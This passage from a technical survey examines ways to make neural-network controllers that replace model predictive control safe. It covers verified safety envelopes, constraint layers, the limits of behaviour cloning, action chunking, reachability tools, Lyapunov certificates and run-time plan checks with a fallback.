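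The guarantee also depends on the envelope's model. In the car-following model, two cars travelling at 30 m/s have a closing speed of zero, so any positive gap satisfies the invariant. But if the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car at only 5 m/s², the front car needs about 56 m to stop and the rear car about 90 m. The rear car must therefore keep a gap of at least 34 m, even if it brakes immediately.

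Prebet and colleagues proved an envelope safe for this harder case, in which the front car can brake or accelerate at any time and the rear car's reaction time and braking force vary. They then trained a network to choose whether the rear car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. The rear car crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs in which the front car made an emergency stop. The researchers think such stops were rare in training.

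A second, smaller network, trained with many more emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 random test runs, but verification found 11,059 regions where it could choose an unsafe action. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes when the front car drove normally and 8,713 when it braked hard.

The envelope proof rules out crashes when the car brakes fully, but a small share of the crashes, 181 and 40 in the two sets of simulations, happened under full braking. These crashes occurred because the simulator's time steps were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps. Prebet and colleagues also found that the "brake" command in the simulator's original setup could make the car accelerate, because it only lowered the target speed, which might still be above the car's current speed. They had to change the setup before the proof could apply.

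Small errors in carrying out an action are another problem. In the braking example, suppose the gap is exactly 40 m at a closing speed of 20 m/s, so only full braking is permitted. If the brakes deliver 4.95 m/s² instead of 5, the gap a second later is 22.48 m, but the car needs 22.65 m. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) show in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that the original car-following envelope has this weakness.

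They revised the envelope and proved that it tolerates bounded errors. Under the revised envelope, they proved the car network safe for errors of up to 1 in the acceleration. This proof took 9 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for exact arithmetic. The proof also succeeded for the two safe aircraft networks with a small error bound. Finally, they generated low-precision code for the networks and kept its rounding errors within these bounds, so the guarantee covers the arithmetic on the chip as well as the idealised network.

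Their test also detects envelopes that permit no action in some state. The safety proof for such an envelope can still succeed, because the proof considers only permitted actions, but no network can pass the check at that state.

### Building the restriction into the network

All the networks above had to pass a check after training, and most failed at least once. An alternative is to restrict the network before training so that it can't represent an unsafe controller. Choosing a large enough network, as Ferlez and Shoukry do, is not sufficient, because training may still fail to find the safe weights.

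Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, restrict the weights themselves. On each of its affine pieces, a ReLU network follows a law of the form u = Kx + b. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the state space into cells and the possible values of K and b into groups.
2. For each cell and group, compute every state that the plant could reach in one step.
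3. For each cell, keep only the groups that are safe.
4. Train a small network for each cell. During training, adjust the weights whenever necessary so that every affine piece belongs to a safe group.
5. Combine the small networks into one.

In the small example, every law u = Kx with K between −2.2 and −0.2 keeps the state within the limits. If a training step moves K to −0.1, the adjustment moves it back to −0.2. The controller is then safe, but the loop is x⁺ = x, so the state never moves towards zero. Sun and Shoukry's guarantee has the same limitation. It ensures safety however the training goes, but whether the controller reaches the goal depends on the training and must be verified separately. If that verification fails, it may be enough to retrain only some of the small networks.

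Other methods restrict the output instead of the weights. In the small example, a final layer could clip the output to the range from −1 − 1.2x to 1 − 1.2x. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more general layer that replaces the proposed control input with the nearest one in a permitted set that can change with the state. Because this layer is in place during training, rather than added afterward as a filter, the network learns to perform well with it. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) proposes a similar layer for constraints that are affine in the control input.

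Finding the nearest permitted input is simplest when the permitted set is convex, meaning it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. The set is not convex for a vehicle that can pass an obstacle on either side but can't drive straight ahead. *ShardNet* (2026) handles sets made of several convex pieces, and its experiments cover controllers for double integrators.

*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) instead restricts the learner to feedback gains that all keep the safe set invariant. Even a poor choice during training is therefore safe if the model is correct.

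With these methods, engineers don't have to search a trained network for unsafe actions, so the number of ReLUs matters much less than it does for Mosaic. But a layer that finds the nearest permitted input may have to solve a small optimisation problem at every step, which uses up some of the computing time that replacing the original controller was supposed to save. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) also notes that existing networks with hard constraints trade smoothness against constraint satisfaction. In the small example, clipping puts a kink in the control law wherever the output reaches a limit.

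## Learning from recorded demonstrations alone

Engineers replacing an MPC or a table can compute its output at any state. In robotics, they often have only recordings of a person or a controller, the *demonstrator*, doing the task. *Behaviour cloning* trains a network to reproduce the recorded control inputs. Schoellig and colleagues group it with approximate MPC because both fit a network to pairs of states and inputs from an expert. But engineers working from recordings may not know the plant's equations, and they can't find out what the demonstrator would have done in a state it never visited.

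### Error in the recordings and error in execution

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, compare two quantities for a task of H steps:

- *Demonstration error* is the typical difference between the network's input and the demonstrator's at the states the demonstrator visits, added up over the H steps.
- *Execution error* is the extra cost when the network itself controls the plant. The cost of each step lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the state and input do.

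Training lowers only the demonstration error. In the small example, suppose every recording starts at x = 0. The reference law u = −0.7x keeps the state there, so every training sample pairs the state 0 with the input 0. A network that outputs u = 0.3x fits these samples perfectly but makes the closed loop x⁺ = 1.5x. A disturbance of 0.001 then takes the state past its limit in 18 steps. This is an example of *compounding error*, in which a small deviation takes the plant to states that no recording covers, where the network's output causes a larger deviation.

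The growth is much slower when there are only finitely many actions, as in chess. If the network picks a wrong move with probability p at each step, and a mistake can spoil at most the remaining H steps, the expected loss is at most about pH². *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) credits this quadratic growth to Ross and Bagnell. With continuous actions, a network is almost always slightly wrong, so p is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Rounding the actions to a finite list doesn't automatically help, because the rounding errors can compound too. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the effect of these errors grows only polynomially with H if the dynamics are stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition.

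### Exponential growth on a stable plant

The plant in the small example is unstable without control, so errors are expected to grow. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can also grow exponentially when the plant is stable both on its own and under the demonstrator, even if the plant and the demonstrator are smooth and deterministic. Their notion of stability, which is much like contraction, requires any two runs that receive the same inputs to approach each other exponentially fast.

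They construct a family of such plants and demonstrators in which n recordings are enough to bring the demonstration error down to about εₙ. But whatever algorithm produces the network, if the network is "simple", there is a plant in the family on which its execution error is at least a constant times

min{1.05ᴴ·εₙ, 1/(ML²)}.

A simple network's output depends only on the current state, and any randomness in it has the same distribution in every state. Its average output has a slope of at most L, and that slope changes at a rate of at most M. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for a task of 100 steps and 17,000 for 200 steps. The other term caps this growth, and the cap is lower for networks that are steep or sharply curved. ReLU networks have kinks, so they generally have no finite M and the theorem doesn't cover them.

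More recordings reduce the demonstration error only slowly. The factor 1.05ᴴ doubles about every 14 steps, so the error must halve to compensate. In the construction, the error with n recordings is εₙ = n^(−s/k), where k is the number of variables in the function the network has to learn and s measures how smooth that function is. With k = 4 and s = 2, every 14 extra steps would require about four times as many recordings.

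### Two plants with identical recordings

The proof uses two plants that the recordings cannot tell apart. Each has two state variables, a and b, and two inputs, u and v. With one choice of the paper's parameter, they are:

| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next a | 1.25a + 0.375b + u | −0.9375a + 0.375b + u |
| Next b | −0.375a + 0.5b + v | 0.5b + v |
| Demonstrator's u | −1.25a − 0.375b | 0.9375a − 0.375b |
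| Demonstrator's v | 0.375a | 0 |

In both cases, the demonstrator sends a to zero in one step and halves b. The recordings start with a = 0, so a stays at zero, and both demonstrators apply u = −0.375b and v = 0. The recordings therefore contain no examples of how to respond when a is not zero.

Near zero, a smooth network that fits the recordings has the form u = ka − 0.375b for some number k. The next value of a is then (1.25 + k)a in plant 1 and (k − 0.9375)a in plant 2. For a to shrink, k must lie between −2.25 and −0.25 in plant 1 but between −0.0625 and 1.9375 in plant 2, so no k works for both. The best compromise, k ≈ −0.16, makes a grow by about 9% per step in either plant, or 88-fold in 50 steps.

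Both plants would be stable with no input. In plant 1, when a is positive, it pushes b down, and the lower b then pulls a back toward zero. The demonstrated input u = −0.375b cancels exactly this pull. The demonstrator can safely cancel it because it also corrects a directly, but that correction never appears in the recordings.

In the full construction, a first becomes nonzero through an approximation error. Half the recordings start in a separate region, where the demonstrator uses a nonlinear function to send the state to zero in one step. The network approximates this function only to within about εₙ, so it misses zero by about that much in the direction of a. The recordings from this region don't help identify the plant, because the state stays at zero after the first step.

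### Which assumptions matter

The result depends on the dynamics being unknown. Engineers who knew the plant could consider only networks that make its loop stable. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the execution error would then be at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the demonstration error, however long the task. The constants C and ρ describe how quickly deviations die out under the network. In the small example, a network with slope −0.7 has C = 1, ρ = 0.5 and L = 0.7, so the factor is 5.4.

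The algorithm must also have no further contact with the plant or the demonstrator. Under that restriction, the choice between cloning, offline reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning makes no difference, nor does knowing the cost.

Controllers that are not simple can get around this particular construction. Consider a plant x⁺ = ±ρx + u with ρ > 1, where the sign is fixed but unknown. A controller that alternates between u = −ρx and u = ρx reaches zero within two steps whichever sign is correct. A controller with memory can instead infer the sign from the result of its first move. But if the plant may be unstable without control and has enough state variables, then for any algorithm and any kind of controller there is a case where the execution error is at least a constant times 2ᴴ·εₙ, until it reaches a fixed cap.

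### What happened in simulation

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a slightly milder version of plant 1, extended to four state variables. They trained each network on 8,192 recordings and ran it for up to 32 steps from 80 starting states. They measured how far the state moved in the direction of a, which the demonstrator keeps at zero.

As training continued, the cloned network's error on held-out recordings fell while its deviation in execution rose. Held-out recordings come from the same narrow set of states as the training data, so testing on them can't reveal this fault. A diffusion policy, whose output is random, deviated less than the cloned network. It deviated even less when it produced 4 or 8 control inputs at once and applied them without measuring the state in between, and its error no longer grew exponentially.

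Random inputs scored better than every trained network, even though they don't copy the demonstrator at all, because the plant settles down if the controller leaves it roughly alone. A good score on this measure therefore doesn't show that a network copies the demonstrator. The experiment also combined chunks only with diffusion policies, so it doesn't show how much chunks would help an ordinary network.

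### Agreement in a tube around the recorded path

Imitation is easier if the demonstrator recovers well from errors. *TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this as *incremental input-to-state stability*, which means that two runs from the same state stay within a distance γ(e) of each other if one has input errors of at most e. The earlier distance bound for contracting loops is a special case, with γ(e) = 2e in the small example.

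With this property, the network needs to be accurate only in a tube around the demonstrator's path. In the small example, to keep the state in a tube of radius r, the error must be at most r/2 throughout the tube. While the state is in the tube, the errors are then too small to push it out.

The recordings cover only the centre of the tube, so Pfrommer and colleagues also train the network to match the demonstrator's slopes there. The earlier slope-based error bound then applies around the path. With an error of at most 0.01 on the path, g = 0.1 and M = 1, the error at a distance r is at most 0.01 + 0.1r + 0.5r². For r = 0.03 this is 0.0135, below the permitted r/2 = 0.015, so the state stays within 0.03 of the path. If the slopes could differ by 0.6, the bound would exceed r/2 for every r, and the argument would fail.

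The number of derivatives needed depends on the demonstrator. If γ(e) shrinks faster than e, ordinary cloning can be enough. If it shrinks only as fast as √e, the theorem also requires second derivatives.

In the two-plant example, knowing one slope would settle the question, because the slope of the demonstrator's response to a is −1.25 in one plant and 0.9375 in the other. A designer can get slopes from an MPC but not from a recording of a person. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) builds on TaSIL and keeps its assumption that the demonstrator's loop is incrementally stable.

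### Recording the demonstrator's corrections

Ordinary cloning also works if the recordings are spread out enough. Simchowitz and colleagues require that, at each step after the first, the demonstrator's state has a probability density that doesn't change too abruptly and puts little probability near the edge of the region it covers. If the demonstrator's loop is also incrementally stable and both control laws are smooth, the execution error grows at most in proportion to H, apart from a small term for states near the edge. This holds even if the plant is unstable without control. Recordings confined to the line a = 0 fail the density condition. Good controllers tend to produce such narrow data because they rarely let the state stray.

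Engineers can deliberately spread the data by adding random noise to the demonstrator's inputs in some of the runs, as Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) do in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The plant receives the noisy input, but the recording stores the one the demonstrator intended. In the two-plant example, the noise moves *a* away from zero, and the demonstrator's next input shows how to correct it. The noise doesn't have to push the state in every direction, because it enters through the same inputs as the network's errors and so moves the state most in the directions where those errors move it most.

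Zhang and colleagues prove that if half the runs have noise and half don't, the squared deviation in execution is at most proportional to the task length times the squared imitation error. With noise in every run, the recordings would drift away from the path that the network is supposed to follow. The proof assumes that the plant and demonstrator are smooth, and they note that MPC may not satisfy this. In simulation, the method performed about as well as interactive methods, but it performed very badly when the noisy inputs were recorded instead of the intended ones.

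The best-known interactive method is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Train a network on the recordings.
2. Let the network control the plant.
3. Ask the demonstrator what it would have done at each state the network visited.
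4. Add the answers to the data, retrain, and repeat.

Ross and colleagues prove that, under additional assumptions, this method finds a controller that performs well on the states it visits itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cautions that the bounds depend on the lowest error achievable at those states and don't guarantee performance from a finite amount of data.

DAgger suits MPC because step 3 only requires solving the MPC problem at more states. This step is harder when the expert is a person. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the person and the network makes the system oscillate, so the person struggles to give useful corrections. HG-DAgger, a variant, lets the person decide when to take over. ThriftyDAgger requests help only in states it estimates to be unfamiliar or risky, so it depends on the accuracy of those estimates. Early networks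 can also control the plant badly, which matters more on hardware than in simulation. On simulated walking robots, Pfrommer and colleagues nearly matched or beat standard DAgger without any interaction by adding slopes to ordinary cloning.

### Action chunking

Most large robot-learning systems now use *action chunking*, in which the network outputs the next several inputs and the robot applies them before the network receives another state measurement. Zhang and colleagues prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially if the plant is stable without control and the chunks are long enough. During a chunk, the network can't react to its own errors, and the plant's stability has time to shrink them.

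For example, suppose the real plant is plant 1, but the network responds to a as the demonstrator of plant 2 would. If the network reads the state at every step, a grows by a factor of 2.19 per step. If it instead plans a whole chunk using the equations of plant 2, it responds to a for only one step, because in plant 2 that would bring a to zero. In plant 1, a rises to about three times its starting value and then decays. With chunks of 24 steps, a ends each chunk about 7% smaller than it began. Longer chunks shrink a more, and 24 steps are also enough if the two plants are swapped.

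Chunking worsens control of an unstable plant. In the small example, a deviation grows by 20% per step while the controller acts without feedback, so it more than quadruples over eight steps. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking badly hurt performance on a simulated running robot for this reason. Chunking often works better on robot arms, because the network commands positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them, which makes the combined system stable. The network still doesn't correct for disturbances during a chunk.

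In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) question whether the chunks themselves are necessary. They also tested *delayed* policies, which compute a new input at every step but from an observation several steps old. The table gives success rates on 90 household-style manipulation tasks (Libero-90) and one difficult assembly task (Tool Hang), all learned from human demonstrations.

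| | Libero-90 | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| New input at every step | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Fixed delay | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| Random delay at each step | 93.6% | 71.8% |

They attribute this partly to older observations having accumulated less error. For plants and policies that don't amplify differences in their inputs, they prove a worst-case growth factor of (k + 1)^(H/k) for both chunks and delays of k steps, compared with 2ᴴ for an ordinary policy. With H = 100 and k = 10, this lowers the factor from about 10³⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁰, which is still far too large for a useful guarantee. Zhang and colleagues get a much better bound by assuming that the plant is stable.

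Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest of the benefit to two other effects. First, training on several delays works like averaging several models, which would explain why random delays did so much better than a fixed one on Tool Hang. Second, people pause, for example when gripping a drawer handle, and a network given only the current state has no information about how long the pause has lasted. A standard MPC computes its control input from the current state and doesn't pause this way, so a network that replaces it would not benefit from the second effect.

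### Why the covering guarantees still hold

These lower bounds don't contradict the covering argument, which assumes a known plant model and samples throughout the region. In the two-plant example, the samples would include states where a is not zero. At a = 0.1 and b = 0, the demonstrator applies u = −0.125 in plant 1 and about 0.094 in plant 2, so the data distinguish the two plants. If the network's error is at most ε at every state in the region, the error can't keep growing with the deviation. Both demonstrators send a to zero in one step, so a network within ε of the right demonstrator keeps |a| at most ε for as long as it runs.

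Training and checking a network only on the MPC's own trajectories takes far fewer samples than a covering grid, but it gives up this protection. Engineers who do this are in much the same position as someone with only recordings, except that they still have the model and the MPC, so they can run DAgger in simulation.

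## Verifying the new closed loop directly, and keeping the original as a fallback

Engineers who have a model of the plant can treat the network as a new controller and prove directly that its closed loop is safe or stable, without comparing the network with the reference controller. If they can't prove this, they can check the network's decisions while the system runs and keep a safe plan ready in case a check fails.

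### Following a set of states forward

Reachability analysis computes every state that the loop could reach from a set of starting states:

1. Choose the starting set, usually a box that gives a range for each state variable.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that set.
3. Use the plant model to bound the next states, and enclose them in a new set with a simple shape.
4. Repeat from the new set.

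The sets contain every state the loop can reach, so if none of them includes a forbidden state, the loop is safe for that number of steps. They usually contain other states too, so a set may include a forbidden state that the loop never reaches.

This over-approximation can grow quickly. In the small example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the network outputs exactly −0.7x. The output then lies between −0.7 and 0.7, and 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2. Adding the two ranges gives a next state between −1.9 and 1.9, although the true next state always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The bound is loose because the ranges are added as if they were independent, when in fact the output is negative whenever x is positive. Repeating the calculation widens the range by a factor of 1.9 at every step.

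Bounding the output with lines instead of constants solves this problem. If the output lies between −0.7x − 0.05 and −0.7x + 0.05, the next state lies between 0.5x − 0.05 and 0.5x + 0.05. The state's magnitude is at most 0.55 after one step and 0.325 after two.

Enclosing the states in simple shapes also makes the computed set grow. Suppose a loop with two state variables rotates the state by 45 degrees around the target at each step, so that every state is back where it started after eight steps. If the analysis encloses the states in an upright square at every step, each new square must be 1.41 times as wide as the last to contain the rotated one. After eight steps, the square is 16 times as wide as the original.

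A calculation of 50 steps normally proves nothing about step 51. But if a later set lies entirely inside an earlier one, the loop can never leave the sets already computed. With the linear bounds above, this happens after one step. In harder problems, the over-approximation often grows too fast for this to happen.

### What the reachability tools can handle

Developers of these tools compare them every year in a friendly competition, ARCH-COMP. In 2026, four tools took part in the category for neural network controllers, with 12 benchmark problems, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe. Three of the plants show the typical scale:

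| Plant | State variables | Network | Time covered | Control decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | 50 |
| Cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 3 hidden ReLU layers | 20 s | 20 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | 10 s | 50 |

The unicycle's network learned from an MPC, so a proof about it is a proof about a replacement network.

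The starting sets are small. For the cart, each variable starts within a range 0.1 wide and must stay within a range 4 wide, so covering the whole permitted region would take 2.56 million proofs. Each proof also covers only a short time. In the car-following problem, the front car begins to brake at about 32 m/s. When the analysis ends five seconds later, that car is still moving at about 23 m/s and slowing down.

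The tools differ mainly in how they limit the over-approximation. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which are shapes that can have curved edges. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach describe the plant's motion with polynomials plus an error interval, and CROWN-Reach also splits the starting set into smaller pieces and analyses them in parallel. immrax models the network as updating its output continuously instead of holding it until the next decision, so its results apply to a slightly different loop from the benchmark's.

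Some tools also simulate individual runs to look for violations, which is called falsification. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish this from verification because finding no violation doesn't prove that none exists.

*ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) describes tool speed-ups of up to tenfold over the previous year, and Sasaki and colleagues report further notable speed-ups for JuliaReach on some benchmarks.

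### Functions that prove a property for all time

A Lyapunov function removes the time limit. It assigns each state a number V(x), which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Suppose that a set containing the target is invariant and that at every state in it

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Every trajectory that starts in the set then converges to the target. The condition involves only one step, so nobody has to follow the trajectories.

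For example, suppose a network for the small example outputs u = −1.8x for positive x and u = −0.4x for negative x. The closed loop is then x⁺ = −0.6x for positive x and 0.8x for negative x. With V = x², the next value of V is 0.36V or 0.64V, so V falls by at least 36% at every step. The state stays between −1 and 1 and converges to zero. At x = 1, this network differs from the reference law by 1.1, more than twice the error that the reference loop tolerates in general.

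A barrier certificate proves safety but not convergence. It is a function h that is zero or positive at safe states and negative elsewhere. In a discrete-time loop, it is enough to show that h(x⁺) ≥ 0 whenever h(x) ≥ 0. With h = 1 − x², the network above passes because h(x⁺) is at least 0.36. The network from the discussion of envelopes, which sends every state to −0.9, also passes because h(x⁺) is always 0.19. Its closed loop has no Lyapunov function for the target x = 0, because the state doesn't stay there.

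Unlike an envelope proof, either function certifies only one particular controller. If engineers retrain the network, they have to check the condition again.

Stability proofs usually cover only a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the loop converges. In *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it unlikely that a network will stabilise its plant from every starting state. Input limits are one reason. If |u| can't exceed 0.1 in the small example, no controller can bring the state back from beyond 0.5, because the plant pushes it outwards by more than 0.1 per step there.

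### Checking the condition at every state

The Lyapunov condition has to hold at infinitely many states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a program called α,β-CROWN can check this. The program treats the network, the plant and V as a single calculation and computes linear bounds on the result over a box of states. If the bounds don't show whether the condition holds, it splits the box and computes new bounds for each part.

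A simplified version with constant bounds shows why splitting works. Take κ = 0.1 and the positive side of the network above, where V(x⁺) = 0.36x². For x between 0.5 and 1, V(x⁺) is at most 0.36 and 0.9V(x) is at least 0.225, which proves nothing. Now split the range at 0.75:

- Between 0.5 and 0.75, V(x⁺) is at most 0.203 and 0.9V(x) is at least 0.225, so the condition holds.
- Between 0.75 and 1, V(x⁺) is at most 0.36 and 0.9V(x) is at least 0.506, so it holds here too.

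Splitting doesn't help with a box that contains the target, because the lower bound on V(x) there is zero while the upper bound on V(x⁺) is always slightly positive. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance or leave out a small region around the target. In one of their code examples, κ is 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.000001. For V = x², a check with these values proves only that the state ends up within about 0.003 of zero, so exact convergence needs a separate argument.

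Graphics processors can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, which makes the method fast. Unlike an MILP, it also works with nonlinear plants and smooth activation functions. Each run starts with a quick search for a violation and ends with a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive time-out.

The same program can include disturbances. The condition then becomes V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ(w) bounds how much a disturbance w can raise V. If ψ(w) never exceeds ν, the set where V ≤ ρ is invariant as long as ν ≤ κρ. For the network above, V = |x| gives κ = 0.2 and ρ = 1, so the loop stays within its limits under any disturbance of up to 0.2 per step.

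### Training a controller and its certificate together

The program can check a Lyapunov function but doesn't supply one. A common solution is to make V adjustable and train it together with the controller, using counterexamples. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, did this as follows:

1. Pick random states and move each one in the direction that makes the violation of the Lyapunov condition worse.
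2. Add the resulting states to the training data.
3. Adjust the controller and V to reduce the violations at all the states collected so far.
4. Repeat, starting with a small box of states and gradually enlarging it.
5. After training, run α,β-CROWN to find the largest region for which it can prove the condition.

Earlier methods ran a slow, exact solver in every round of training to find counterexamples. Yang and colleagues found that the faster search in step 1 was good enough, so they needed the slow verification only at the end.

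They also changed the condition itself. Earlier work required V to fall throughout the box and then certified the largest region of the form V < ρ that fits inside it. In two dimensions with V = x₁² + x₂², that region is a disc, which covers 79% of the square around it. The corresponding ball in six dimensions covers only 8% of its box. Yang and colleagues instead require each state in the box to meet one of two conditions:

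- V falls, and the next state is still in the box.
- V is at least ρ, so the state is outside the region they want to certify.

The certified region can then extend to the edges of the box, and V may rise at states outside the region. This change was essential for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, because under the old condition the search kept finding counterexamples no matter how long training ran.

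| System | What the controller measures | Variables in the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | full state | 2 | 33 s |
| Pendulum | angle only | 4 | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor | full state | 6 | 1.1 h |
| Planar quadrotor | six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 h |

When the controller can't measure the full state, a second network estimates it, and the estimation errors become extra variables in the proof. The resulting proofs were the first formal stability proofs for neural controllers that rely on such estimates. The pendulum test, in which the controller measured only the angle, was also demanding because the motor could supply only a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Earlier work on pendulums with full measurements had allowed more than eight times that torque.

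A computed proof is reliable only if the program that produced it is correct. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier verification of a six-variable aircraft model had skipped parts of the region it was meant to check. When the program's developers corrected it, the verification failed.

Li and colleagues point out that training on counterexamples often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce a network that is hard to verify. They recommend certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds and trains on boxes of states instead of single states. For each box, the verifier bounds how badly the condition could fail anywhere inside, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. If a box still fails, the program splits it. For the planar quadrotor, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

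Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, impose the guarantee throughout training. They describe the activation functions and the uncertain parts of the plant with integral quadratic constraints, which reduces the stability condition to matrix inequalities. Training improves the controller's reward while ensuring that its parameters satisfy these inequalities. The same approach can limit how strongly disturbances affect the output. They demonstrate it in simulations of a pendulum and a flexible rod attached to a cart.

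The controllers in these experiments were trained to be easier to certify, not to imitate an MPC. A network trained only to match an MPC's outputs may be much harder to certify. Engineers could continue training it with one of these methods, but its outputs might then drift from the MPC's. The number of state variables also remains a serious limit. Yang and colleagues call their largest systems moderate in size and name cameras as a future challenge.

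### Checking each plan before using it

A run-time check avoids the need to prove anything about the network in advance. One option is to keep the MPC solver running and give it the network's output as a starting guess. This preserves the MPC's guarantees, but its computing time remains unpredictable. *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which such a starting guess halved the solving time for linear plants, and others in which it increased the average time for nonlinear ones.

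Hose and colleagues remove the solver but keep the rest of the MPC problem, including its constraints, its cost and the backup law for the end of the horizon. Their network outputs a plan for the whole horizon instead of a single input. At every step, the controller does the following:

1. It measures the state, and the network proposes a plan.
2. It simulates the plan with the plant model and checks that the plan respects every limit and ends in the terminal set.
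3. If the plan passes, the controller compares its cost with that of a stored safe plan and chooses the cheaper one. If the plan fails, the controller uses the stored plan.
4. It applies the first input of the chosen plan. It then drops that input and adds one from the backup law at the end, which gives the stored plan for the next step.

Suppose the small example starts at x = 0.9 with a stored plan whose first input is −0.63, and the network with the narrow spike outputs −0.03. The simulation predicts a next state of 1.05, so the controller rejects the network's output and applies −0.63.

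The controller always has a safe plan, by the same shifting argument that gives an MPC its recursive feasibility. Shifting a plan also lowers its cost by at least the cost of the step just taken, and the controller never switches to a plan with a higher cost. The costs of all the steps therefore add up to no more than the cost of the first plan, so they must shrink to zero, and the state converges to the target.

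The run-time check keeps the loop safe regardless of the network's quality, even if a random number generator replaces the network. The exception tables described for ACAS Xu and similar systems also override a network where it is wrong, but engineers have to find those states in advance. The run-time check requires only a safe first plan in advance, for example from solving the MPC problem once.

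Hose and colleagues tested the scheme in simulation on a stirred tank reactor with two state variables and a quadcopter with ten:

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs, with the check | 100% | 100% |
| Steps that used the stored plan | 48.8% | 8.16% |
| Time per step, with the check | 0.083 ms | 0.211 ms |
| Time for the MPC solver | 430 ms | 1,592 ms |

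In one run, the network alone flew the quadcopter into a wall. With the check, the quadcopter followed the stored plan for three steps and avoided the wall.

The check takes far less computation than the original controller because it simulates one plan once, whereas the solver has to improve a plan repeatedly. Even one solver iteration took about ten times as long as the whole procedure, though Hose and colleagues note that the solver was slow partly because it started each problem from scratch. The check can also handle more state variables than the proofs above because it follows a single trajectory instead of a set of states.

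Training the quadcopter network still required 9.6 million solved examples, which took about 4,100 processor-core hours. The trained network produced a valid plan at only 72% of random test states.

### What the network adds when the fallback is good

The reactor controller rejected the network's plan and used its stored one in almost half of all steps. In 99.9% of those rejections, the network's plan had a worse objective value than the stored plan, and in only 0.2% did it break a state limit. These rejections don't necessarily mean the network was useless, because the stored plan is often the remainder of an earlier network plan. If that plan was good, a new one with small errors will often have a slightly worse objective value. Safety was the main problem for the quadcopter, where 72.5% of the rejected plans broke a state limit.

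Close imitation can reduce how often the safety check rejects the network's plans. Hose and colleagues train the network on a robust MPC, so a plan always passes the check if each of its inputs differs from the MPC's by no more than the tolerated error.

*Towards Safe Learning-Based Non-Linear Model Predictive Control through Recurrent Neural Network Modeling* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a network called Sequential-AMPC for this scheme. It generates a plan's inputs one at a time with the same weights, so a longer horizon doesn't require a larger network. In the revised version of the paper, the network learns without solved MPC examples. The training program simulates each proposed plan and adjusts the weights to reduce its cost and constraint violations.

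The original cost test proved too strict. The controller applied only 4.4% of the network's proposals on a robot arm and 35.7% on a vehicle. A looser test allows a proposal to cost slightly more than the stored plan, with a tolerance that shrinks along with the cost of the preceding step. If the tolerance is at most 90% of that step's cost, for example, the total cost still falls by at least 10% of the step's cost, so the loop still converges. A fixed tolerance would not guarantee convergence. With the looser test, the controller applied 97.1% of the proposals on the arm and 98.3% on the vehicle.

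Clement and colleagues also ran the stored plan without the network, which shows how much the network contributes. The table gives the extra cost compared with solving the MPC problem at every step. The good first plan comes from the MPC itself, and the poor one comes from an MPC with an input penalty 100 times as large.

| Plant (state variables) | Good first plan, no network | Good first plan, with network | Poor first plan, no network | Poor first plan, with network |
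|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter (10) | 1.59% | 0.10% | 11.2% | 0.85% |
| Chain of masses (9) | 0.05% | 0.02% | 70.6% | 0.88% |
| Vehicle (4) | 0.04% | 0.02% | 18.0% | 0.10% |
| Robot arm (14) | 0.00% | 0.26% | 71.3% | 5.3% |

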